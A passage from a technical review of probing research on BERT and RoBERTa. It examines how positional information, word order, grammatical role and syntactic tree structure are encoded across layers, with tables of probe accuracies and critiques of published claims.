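Picking a token at random would be right in 3 to 10% of sentences. The perceptron receives one vector at a time, so it can succeed only if that vector encodes the token's position.

At layers 1 to 3, accuracy was nearly perfect for all eight positions. From layer 4 on, it fell sharply as $n$ increased. Lin and colleagues concluded that BERT discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, "possibly in favor of hierarchical information". They had reason to suspect this because, in another experiment in the same paper, a probe got better over the first few layers at finding a sentence's main auxiliary verb.

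The study compared the 12 layers with two baselines. Probes on the ordinary layer 0 vector were among the most accurate, and probes on the same vector without its position embedding were the least accurate. The second baseline measures how well a probe can guess a word's position from the word alone. For example, "the" begins many sentences, while a full stop rarely comes third.

The baselines work as rough limits because BERT cannot create positional information that its input lacks. Suppose the position embeddings are missing, and let $P$ be a matrix that puts the words in a different order. The queries, keys and values then change order in the same way, and attention gives

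$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^{T}P^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)PV = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Without position embeddings, reordering BERT's input tokens would only reorder the vectors that self-attention outputs. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so it would not add any information about order. "Chef" would therefore have the same vector at every layer in "The chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef".

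Experimental results match the algebra. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model chooses between when it fills a gap, was 4.3 with them and 354.0 without. The result does not apply to models like GPT, in which a token can draw only on the words to its left. According to *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), such a model encodes position without position embeddings, even when its weights are random.

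A later layer could in principle make position easier for a probe to read than layer 0 does, but the probe's accuracy drops far too much after layer 3 for this to matter.

Lin and colleagues suggest that accuracy is higher for small $n$ because only a few parts of speech commonly begin a sentence, so a probe can rule out many tokens by their part of speech. This cue no longer helps by position 9, where almost any part of speech can occur. If they are right, some of the upper layers' success at positions 2 and 3 comes from part of speech, and those scores overstate how much exact positional information the layers hold.

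### How long positional information lasts

Later papers often repeat the result as a general fact about BERT. *Out of Order* (2020), for example, describes positional information as fading out from layer 4. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) also cites the loss of position after layer 3, but reports that one can still identify the original word from most tokens' vectors throughout the model.

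Luo and colleagues repeated the position test with a different design. They trained one linear probe per layer to choose among 300 positions, using sentences from film reviews. The bottom three layers of BERT-base again gave almost perfect accuracy, but the position information declined gradually above them. RoBERTa-base retained more of it in its upper layers than BERT-base did.

They also found that the 557th of the 768 numbers in BERT-base's vectors is the smallest in 96.6% of all vectors and contributes the most to the position probe at every layer. They link this outlier to position, partly because it also appears in the embedding of position 1. Its contribution to the probe is weak evidence for the link because the probe had no constant term, and an input that hardly varies between tokens can serve as one without containing any information about position. Better evidence is that such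 outliers appeared in their own RoBERTa models only when the models had position embeddings.

All these probes require the exact position, so a guess of 8 for the ninth token counts as an error. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) used more forgiving measures on the final layer of a RoBERTa-base model. They fitted a linear regression to predict a word's position as a number, and it explained 68% of the variance in position for words that were not in its training data. A logistic regression given two words' vectors correctly identified which word came first about 81% of the time. For a model without position embeddings, the two results were 3% and about 50%.

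A regression can reach an $R^2$ of 0.68 even if results on the $n$th-token task are poor. If positions are spread evenly from 1 to 20, their standard deviation is about 5.8, and the regression's typical error would be $5.8 \times \sqrt{0.32} \approx 3.3$ positions. A regression with that error can distinguish the beginning of a sentence from its end but not the fifth word from the sixth. Since RoBERTa retains more positional information than BERT, the $R^2$ for BERT's final layer is probably lower.

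Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured position in a 12-layer BERT without training a probe. They split each vector into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors. The term $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over many texts of the vectors at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the corresponding average for one text over all its positions. The last term is whatever remains. They then calculated two quantities for each layer. The relative norm compares the strongest direction of variation among the positional averages with the strongest direction among all the vectors. The stable rank is roughly the number of dimensions that the positional averages fill. On web text, the results were:

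| Layer | Relative norm of position | Stable rank of position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 9.19 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2.18 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 2.15 |

By this measure, position's share of the variation is still rising at layer 4 and peaks at layer 5 (0.98). But the number of dimensions position occupies falls steadily, from about nine to about two, which could explain why the exact-position probes fail. In nine dimensions, neighbouring positions can point in clearly different directions. On a smooth curve in two or three dimensions, they lie close together and differences between texts blur the boundary between them, though a probe can still tell early positions from late ones. This explanation is only an inference, because Song and Zhong used stretches of 512 tokens, and the first nine positions are a very small part of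 each.

The vectors of some tokens also retain position information better than others. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, plotted the vectors of four frequent tokens in BERT-base uncased and coloured them by position. In the upper layers, the vectors for "the" and "and" showed no positional pattern, but those for the full stop and the separator token were still arranged by position. Lin and colleagues' experiment would have failed almost entirely to detect this because it covered positions 2 to 9 in sentences of at least ten tokens, which nearly always excluded the closing tokens.

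The usual claim is therefore broader than the evidence supports. From layer 4 of BERT-base on, an ordinary word's exact position is hard to recover from that word's own vector with a linear probe, but its approximate position remains recoverable until much later layers.

### Detecting swapped words

BERT-base uncased's scores on bigram shift, the SentEval task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, change across layers in the opposite direction to its scores for position. The table compares the results of Jawahar and colleagues, who used the [CLS] vector, with those of Mohebbi and colleagues, who used the average of all the other token vectors. It also gives scores for sentence length, which Jawahar and colleagues' probe sorted into six bands, while Mohebbi and colleagues' probe predicted the exact number of words.

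| Layer | Bigram shift, [CLS] (%) | Bigram shift, average (%) | Length band, [CLS] (%) | Exact length, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 57 | 93.9 | 91 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 72 | 95.9 | 89 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 84 | 96.2 | 89 |
| 4 | 74.4 | 87 | 94.2 | 85 |
| 5 | 81.4 | 88 | 92.0 | 81 |
| 6 | 82.9 | 90 | 88.4 | 78 |
| 7 | 83.0 | 91 | 83.7 | 70 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 91 | 82.9 | 68 |
| 9 | 87.0 | 91 | 80.1 | 59 |
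| 10 | 86.7 | 91 | 77.0 | 49 |
| 11 | 86.8 | 90 | 73.9 | 43 |
| 12 | 86.4 | 89 | 69.5 | 44 |

For probes trained on the [CLS] vector, accuracy on bigram shift rises from chance at layer 1 to 87.0% at layer 9 and then stays almost level, while accuracy on sentence length declines after layer 3. Length behaves like position because a sentence's length is the position of its last token. Mohebbi and colleagues calculated that, in the upper layers, their length probe relied mainly on the separator and the full stop.

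These results are compatible with the $n$th-token experiment because detecting a swap requires knowledge of English as well as word positions. The layer 0 vectors for "the keys the to cabinet" contain every word's position, but nothing in them marks "the to" as odd. To detect the swap, the model has to combine the positions of neighbouring words with what it learned in training about which words follow which. The result can then stay in the vectors even if the exact positions can no longer be read from them.

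Training matters for bigram shift. BERT with random weights scored 50% on this task at every layer, although its input contains the same kind of positional information. On sentence length, however, the untrained model did better than the trained one from layer 6 up.

The average of the token vectors shows the same thing even more directly. Leaving aside the normalising step, and with all words in one segment, the average at layer 0 of a sentence of $T$ tokens is

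$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i^{(0)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} E_{\text{piece}}(w_i) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} E_{\text{position}}(i) + E_{\text{segment}}$$

Swapping two words changes neither the sum of the word embeddings nor the sum of the position embeddings, so the average input vector is identical for the intact and the altered sentence. By layer 3, a probe on the average classifies 84% of cases correctly, so the first three layers must have changed the token vectors in a way that depends on word order. A probe on the [CLS] vector reaches only 64.9% at the same layer. Much of the rise in [CLS] scores between layers 3 and 9 therefore comes from information reaching [CLS] from tokens that already had it. Probing [CLS] suggests that BERT detects swaps around layer 9, while probing the average suggests that it mostly does so by layer 3 or 4.

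Mohebbi and colleagues also located the information within the sentence. For each token they multiplied its vector by the gradient of the probe's output for the correct answer, which estimates how much the token contributed to that answer:

$$\mathrm{Score}(h_i^{(\ell)}) = \frac{\partial y^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}^{(\ell)}} \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}$$

In altered sentences, the highest scores increasingly fell on the two swapped words over the first few layers. Intact sentences showed no such pattern. A comparison of each word's vector before and after the swap, which requires no probe, showed that the swapped words' vectors changed much more than the others. The size of the change rose and fell with the probe's accuracy from layer to layer. BERT's attention weights also changed mainly around the swapped pair. A bigram shift score therefore largely measures local oddity, and a high score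 does not imply that a layer represents the order of the whole sentence.

### Who did what to whom

English marks subject and object by word order, but a reader can often guess them without it. Given only the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion", almost anyone would take the chef for the subject. A probe can make the same guess, so Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, ran a separate test on the nouns for which it is wrong.

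Researchers trained a probe with 64 hidden units on each layer of BERT-base uncased to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 of each from transitive clauses in parsed English text. They trained one more probe on the word embeddings alone, without position. They called a test noun prototypical if this last probe classified its role correctly, and non-prototypical otherwise.

Accuracy for prototypical nouns was high from layer 0 and stayed about the same throughout. The probe mostly misclassified non-prototypical nouns in the early layers. Its accuracy on them rose gradually through the first half of the network and became reliable only after the middle layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so the average over all nouns is high at every layer. Researchers who reported only this average would conclude that BERT encodes grammatical role from the lowest layer.

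Papadimitriou and colleagues chose the non-prototypical nouns because a probe without context got them wrong, so a probe on the earliest layers was bound to do badly on them. The later rise is therefore more informative than the low starting point.

Their next experiment avoids the problem. They searched the parsed text for clauses whose subject and object were both ordinary nouns of the same number, and swapped the two nouns. This time they did not select for prototypical nouns. Both versions of each sentence contain the same words, so only word order can explain a difference in the probe's answers. Some of the swapped sentences are very strange ("A hand raises her girl"), but in the higher layers the same probes still classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy.

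A probe might still manage this with a crude rule, such as "the earlier noun is the subject". To test for that, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled locally, moving no word by more than two places, so each noun kept its approximate position. These probes did little better than chance on non-prototypical nouns at any layer, but the scrambling did not affect their accuracy on prototypical nouns. BERT therefore needs the exact local order, not just approximate position, to work out an unexpected subject. That order is easiest to read in the lower layers, and its effect on the nouns' vectors becomes clear in the upper half.

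### Shuffled text

If BERT's upper layers were indifferent to order, shuffling a sentence would leave their vectors mostly unchanged. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, tested this on BERT-base cased. They cut sentences into chunks of one to seven words, shuffled the chunks, and compared each word's vector with the vector of the same word in the original sentence. Their distortion measure is

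$$D^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lVert Z^{(\ell)} - P^{-1}\tilde{Z}^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

where $Z^{(\ell)}$ and $\tilde{Z}^{(\ell)}$ hold the standardised vectors of the original and the shuffled sentence, $P^{-1}$ puts the shuffled words back in place, $T$ is the number of words and $d$ the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that nothing changed. A value near $\sqrt{2}$ means that the two sets of vectors are as different as if they were unrelated.

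Alleman and colleagues found that shuffling single words distorted the vectors from the early layers on. Shuffling long chunks, which leaves most words beside their usual neighbours, had little effect until the deeper layers. In models with random weights, the distortion was the same at every layer. They conclude that the lower layers draw on short stretches of text and the upper layers on longer ones. Word order over these longer stretches therefore affects the upper layers' vectors, but the experiment does not show that the order could be reconstructed from them.

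BERT's predictions also depend on word order. *Out of Order* reports a 2020 study by Ettinger in which shuffling the context reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting a missing word by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its original place. They then fine-tuned the model on tasks in normal English, mostly from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. It scored on average only 3.3 points below a model with ordinary training. A model trained on normal text but without position embeddings did far worse. On one inference task, for example, it scored 63.4%, compared with 82.6% for the model trained on shuffled text and 86.1% for the ordinary model.

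Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining for these tasks comes from learning which words occur together, and that a model can learn whatever it needs about word order during fine-tuning. When they shuffled the fine-tuning text as well as the pretraining text, scores dropped noticeably on all but two of the tasks, which suggests that word order still matters to such models.

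Their probes of the final layer again separate information about position from knowledge of normal word order. Training on shuffled text reduced the bigram shift score from 81.8% to 58.4% but raised the sentence length score from 78.9% to 88.3%. A model trained only on shuffled text cannot learn that "the to" is odd, but it can still retain the positions of the words and the full stop.

Ravishankar and colleagues examined the same models and found that position was still fairly easy to read from the final layer after training on shuffled text, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 against 0.68. They take this as a sign that the model retains information about natural word order, but the evidence is weak because the test sentences were in normal order and the model only had to preserve the positions it received. Their more important observation is that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before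 the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a word such as "flightless" stayed together in the right order and the model could learn to attend to adjacent tokens. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tasks. The model trained on shuffled text averaged 1.75 points below the ordinary model on two of them, and 8.1 points below it on the tasks that depend more on context. One of these is to identify which person a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The words alone fit either man, so a reader needs their order to know who was explaining. Accuracy on this task fell from 73.5% to 62.9%. The loss was larger still when Sinha and colleagues tested the pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on the subject-verb agreement sentences of Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg. The ordinary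 model scored the correct verb form higher in 91.2% of cases and the model trained on shuffled text did so in 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

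## Tree depth and hierarchical structure

Probes for tree structure generally do best in the middle of BERT or slightly above it. The published best layers range from 6 to 9 for BERT-base and from 15 to 17 for BERT-large, even though the probing tasks are quite different. Some probes predict one depth for a whole sentence, some predict a depth for each word, and others predict how far apart two words are in the tree or whether a direct link joins them. The choice of layer matters much more for some of these tasks than for others.

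### Depth and distance in one sentence

In the dependency tree of "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the path from "cabinet" to "table" runs through "to", "keys", "are" and "on", so their tree distance is 5. The distances among the verb and the three nouns are:

| | keys | cabinet | are | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| are | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
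| table | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The row for "are" also gives the depths of the nouns, since "are" is the root and a word's depth is its distance from the root. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three steps from it in the tree, where the subject, "keys", is one step away.

Sentence tree depth is a single number for the whole tree, the length of its longest path down from the root. The deepest word here is the "the" before "cabinet", so the dependency tree has a depth of 4. The SentEval task uses phrase-structure trees, which group words into nested phrases and give different depths. For the same sentence, the longest path has five steps, from the sentence node through a noun phrase, a prepositional phrase, a smaller noun phrase and a part-of-speech tag to the word "the".

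The root and all the tree distances determine the depth of every word and of the whole dependency tree. It is impossible to recover the distances from depth alone, because very different trees can have the same depth.

### The structural probe

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt's introduction to his method, explains why a language model might learn tree distances. Its example is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away. A model that takes account of this structure can better predict how the story continues.

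Hewitt and Manning tested whether distances between BERT's vectors match distances in the tree. The vectors also have to encode meaning and much else, so there was no reason to expect a match in the raw vectors. The probe therefore learns a matrix $B$ that maps each vector into a new space, and measures squared distances there:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \left(B(h_i-h_j)\right)^T\left(B(h_i-h_j)\right)$$

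Training adjusts $B$ to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in hand-parsed sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \,\right|$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. A sentence has $|s|^2$ pairs of words, so dividing by this number stops long sentences from dominating. The matrix contains all the probe's parameters and is the same for every sentence, so it has to work as a general measure of distance. This makes the test stricter than using a classifier to predict which words belong together.

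To get a tree from the predicted distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words at the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to start from any word and repeatedly link the nearest unconnected word to the tree. The links have no direction, so the tree does not show which of two linked words governs the other.

A separate probe for word depth supplies the directions. It learns its own matrix, under which the squared length of a word's vector should equal the word's depth:

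$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i} \left|\, \mathrm{depth}(w_i) - \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 \,\right|$$

The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and in any linked pair the deeper word depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked consistently better than plain ones but left the reason open. One possible explanation is geometric. Suppose the root is at the origin and every link in the tree is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the other steps. The path from "keys" to "table" has three links, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is $1+1+1=3$, which is their tree distance. The squared length of each word's vector also equals the word's depth. Plain distances cannot reproduce this tree. "The", "to" and "are" are each one step from "keys" and two steps from one another, so any two of them would have to lie on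 opposite sides of "keys" on a straight line, which is impossible for three points.

### Scores and best layers for the structural probe

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank and used the cased versions of BERT. When the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. Their main measure, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains. They also report how often the depth probe finds the root, and how well the predicted distances and depths correlate with the true ones.

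| Vectors | Links found (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Averages of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
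| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain baseline in the first row links each word to the next without using any vectors. It gets nearly half of the dependency links right because many English dependencies join neighbouring words. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", it would get five of the eight right. BERT-base scores 20 points higher than the strongest baseline, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. None of the baselines is built from BERT, so the comparison does not isolate what BERT's layers add to its own input.

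Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions in the probe's transformed space and found no gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the part of the space that encodes tree distance is small.

For BERT-large, layer 15 recovers more links, but layer 16 is better on the other three measures. For BERT-base, the paper prints scores only for layer 7, and later authors often cite that layer alone. For example, *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) treats it as the layer that encodes the most syntactic information.

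Rogers and colleagues attribute two ranges to Hewitt and Manning, layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large, but neither appears in the text of Hewitt and Manning's paper. The three layers with printed scores all fall inside these ranges. Scores for the remaining layers appear only in a graph of tree distance, whereas Rogers and colleagues write about tree depth. The ranges are best understood as describing the broad top of the tree-distance curve. For word depth, the paper reports scores for only the three layers in its table, which are too few to establish a range.

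### Sentence tree depth

Jawahar and colleagues also found their best result for tree depth in a middle layer, layer 6 of BERT-base uncased, but on a different task. Their probe used the [CLS] vector to classify the whole sentence into one of eight depths, from 5 to 12. The table gives their scores beside those of Liu and colleagues, whose probe predicts whether a link joins two given words.

| Layer | Sentence tree depth (%) | Gain over untrained BERT (points) | Link between two words (%) |
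|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 83.0 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 6.1 | 83.7 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 11.3 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 10.4 | 84.1 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 10.8 | 85.5 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 11.8 | 86.7 |
| 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 88.0 |
| 7 | 40.1 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 88.6 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 10.8 | 88.8 |
| 10 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 88.2 |
| 11 | 36.3 | 7.9 | 87.7 |
| 12 | 34.7 | 6.9 | 85.9 |

The score for sentence tree depth is 41.3% at layer 6 and 40.6% at layer 2. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of one such score is about $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.59 / 10000} \approx 0.5$ points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. Scores across all layers span only 6.6 points. They support the claim that the top layers are worse for this task, but they are weak evidence that layer 6 is the best.

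All the scores are also low compared with the estimated ceiling of 84%. An untrained BERT scores 28 to 30%, and always choosing the most common depth scores 17.9%. A probe on the same [CLS] vectors scored 84.1% on the top constituents task at layer 7, so the vectors do contain information about phrases. Exact depth may be hard to read from one vector, especially since the measure counts an answer of 8 as wrong when the depth is 9.

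Another experiment by Jawahar and colleagues asks what kind of structure best describes the [CLS] vector. They used a tensor product decomposition network, which tries to rebuild a vector from the sentence's words and a "role" for each word:

$$\hat{h} = W \, \mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ comes from BERT's input embedding of word $i$, $r_i$ is a learned vector for the word's role, and $W$ maps the result to the size of a BERT vector. The researchers compared several definitions of a role, including the word's position from the left, its position from the right, and its place in a syntax tree. A definition that gives a smaller error presumably describes the BERT vector better.

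In layers 1 to 4, position from the right did at least as well as every other definition. In layers 5 to 12, the syntax tree always gave the smallest error. At layer 7, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with syntax trees, 0.0201 with positions from the left and 0.0237 with random binary trees. The syntax tree's advantage over position at that layer is modest, at about 11%. The larger error with random trees shows that not just any tree would do.

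### Links between words and phrases above them

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, tested dependency links directly. Their linear probe took the vectors of two words and the element-wise product of those vectors, and predicted whether the first word governs the second. For every true pair, they made a false one by replacing the governor with another word from the sentence, so guessing would be right half the time.

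On the Penn Treebank, accuracy peaked at layer 9 of BERT-base cased and layer 17 of BERT-large cased. These layers are higher than the ones with the best structural probe scores, but accuracy varies little near the peak. In BERT-base, layers 7 to 9 differ by about half a point.

A probe on layer 0, the input embeddings, scores 83.0%, so BERT-base's 12 layers add less than six points. Many links are easy to guess from the two words alone, since "the" never governs "table", for example. A probe on GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word and no information about position, scores 74.1%. BERT's position embeddings may explain part of the gap between GloVe and layer 0, because nearby words are more likely to be linked.

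Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of a link, such as subject or object. In other tasks, probes used a single word's vector to predict the label of the first, second or third phrase above that word in a phrase-structure tree.

| Task | BERT-base, layer 0 (%) | BERT-base, best layer | BERT-large, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, Penn Treebank | 83.0 | 9 (88.8%) | 17 (89.6%) |
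| Link, English Web Treebank | 80.4 | 8 (86.5%) | 17 (87.5%) |
| Type of link, Penn Treebank | 83.5 | 8 (95.9%) | 16 (96.2%) |
| Parent phrase | 84.4 | 7 (95.7%) | 15 (96.1%) |
| Grandparent phrase | 55.9 | 8 (81.0%) | 16 (82.8%) |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 46.1 | 8 (66.7%) | 16 (67.9%) |

A linear probe names phrases less accurately the higher they are in the tree, but the best layer hardly changes. Context matters much more for naming the two higher phrases than for links. Accuracy on the grandparent phrase rises by 25 points from layer 0 to the best layer. These tasks are therefore better evidence than the link task that the middle layers hold tree structure.

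Even at its best layer, the probe misses a third of the great-grandparent phrases. Liu and colleagues investigated this with ELMo, where the linear probe scored 67.5% and a probe with a hidden layer scored 78.8%. A probe that first ran a small recurrent network over all the words in the sentence scored 85.0%, with about the same number of parameters. They concluded that the vectors lack some of the information needed for this task, and that a probe has to gather it from the surrounding words.

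### Main auxiliaries and subject nouns

A probe may succeed on ordinary sentences with a rule that ignores structure. For example, it could identify the main clause's auxiliary verb by choosing the first auxiliary in the sentence, which is usually correct in English. Lin and colleagues designed a test to distinguish such rules from ones based on structure, using perceptrons like those in their position experiment.

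In the 40,000 generated training sentences, the main auxiliary was always the first one, as in "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", so both "choose the first auxiliary" and "choose the auxiliary of the main clause" gave the right answer. In the 10,000 test sentences, another auxiliary came before the main one, as in "the cat that can meow will sleep", so only the second, structural rule gave the right answer, "will" in this example.

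For BERT-base uncased, accuracy on the test sentences rose steeply over the first four layers, was almost perfect from layer 4 to layer 11, and then dipped slightly. For BERT-large uncased, it was above 85% past layer 5. In nearly all the errors, the perceptron chose the first auxiliary. It received one vector at a time, and nothing in its training ruled out the linear rule of choosing the first auxiliary. The vectors must therefore make it easier to separate main-clause auxiliaries from other auxiliaries than to separate first auxiliaries from later ones.

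This difference need not reflect a complete tree. In both the training and test examples, the auxiliary that the probe must reject comes directly after "that", so a vector that encoded only the preceding word could be enough. Lin and colleagues' other test gives some support to this more modest interpretation.

In that test, the probe had to find the subject noun. The training sentences again fitted two rules, since the subject was always the first noun, as in "the bee can sting the boy". One set of test sentences used compounds ("the queen bee can sting") and the other used possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"). In both, the right answer is "bee". The results were much more mixed:

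- On compounds, BERT-base was almost perfect in its later layers, with little decline at the top.
- BERT-large did poorly on compounds at every layer, often below 50%, and its errors were choices of the object noun. Lin and colleagues could not explain this.
- On possessives, both models did poorly. Accuracy rose gradually with depth but remained low.

One suggested explanation is that BERT confuses the possessive "'s" with the short form of "is", as in "she's sleeping", which would make "queen" look like a noun in front of its verb. If so, BERT relies partly on local cues instead of building a unified representation of the whole sentence's structure. The possessive result seriously limits the claim that BERT's middle layers are hierarchical, because a probe with access to a correct tree would have no trouble with "the queen's bee".

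### Nonsense words

Words that are related in meaning are often close in the syntax tree. A probe could link "chef" to "chopped" because chefs chop things, without any information about sentence structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank test sentences with invented words that had the right endings. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" might become "the plocks to the fleen are on the gorth". The tree stays the same, so a probe that had learned only syntax should do as well on these sentences as on the originals.

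The structural probe and the perceptron probe were both trained on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and the layers that gave the best results on normal text. Both learn the same kind of distance, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the final tree right rather than each separate distance. The choice of probe affects the results even on normal text. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that, on multilingual BERT, the perceptron probe found 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English trees, while the structural probe's distances correlated better with the true ones.

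Every model did worse on nonsense words. With the perceptron probe, the share of links found fell by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with BERT's position embeddings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell evaluated the structural probe by distance correlation and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of the given length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, below the 0.584 of a baseline that links neighbouring words in a chain.

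Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probes trained on normal text use meaning as well as structure, so the probes' scores overstate how much syntax they have found. They do not go on to conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes had never seen nonsense words in training and the weakness may lie in the probes. Training them on nonsense sentences too would be a fairer test, but there were too few nonsense words for that. These words are also unusual input for BERT, whose tokenizer will cut many of them into pieces that rarely occur together.

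They also object that an undirected tree without labels is a poor substitute for syntax. For five words there are only $5^{3}=125$ such trees, and some are far more common than others, which a probe can exploit. With directions and 36 possible labels, there would be $5 \times 125 \times 36^4$, or just over a billion.

The experiment provides little evidence about which layer is best, because each model was tested at layers chosen on normal text. If meaning and structure were easiest to read at different layers, the best layer could be different for text with nonsense words.

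### The bias towards nearby words

Word order can inflate tree scores too. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on three sets of controlled sentences. They found that the probes were more likely to treat two words as linked when the words were closer together in the sentence. The probes also represented deeply nested structures poorly, and additional nouns or ungrammatical verb forms interfered with them. The predictability of individual words made no apparent difference.

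The interference contrasts with Hewitt's own examples in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, four sentences with increasing numbers of nouns between subject and verb. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe kept subject and verb close in all four, even though it got other links wrong. Hewitt presented the examples as an illustration and left a thorough test to others, so the controlled sentences are the better evidence.

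A probe's bias towards linking neighbouring words can go unnoticed in an average score, because most syntactic links in ordinary text are short. Some of the 79.8% that Hewitt and Manning report for layer 7 of BERT-base therefore reflects linear distance. But linear distance cannot account for most of that score, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes were far more accurate than both a linear baseline and distances between the raw vectors.

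Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, confirmed the effect. They trained structural probes on BERT-base and four other models and calculated the share of links found for each grammatical relation. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The probes did best on fixed constructions, such as the link between a passive auxiliary and its verb, and worst on links between whole clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Objects were easier to recover than subjects. Distance and the variety of governing words each explained much of the difference between relations. Relations were harder to recover when more diverse words could govern them. How often a relation occurs in the corpus did not explain the differences.

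As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on the RoBERTa model that Sinha and colleagues had trained on shuffled sentences. This model reproduced none of the results, so learning which words occur together is not enough to produce the pattern. The model needs to have learned from sentences in their normal order.

How accurately a probe recovers trees from a model is also a poor guide to the model's grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared models' structural probe scores with their accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The scores did not predict accuracy on subject-verb agreement or most other constructions. The one exception was agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to.

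### From phrases to clauses

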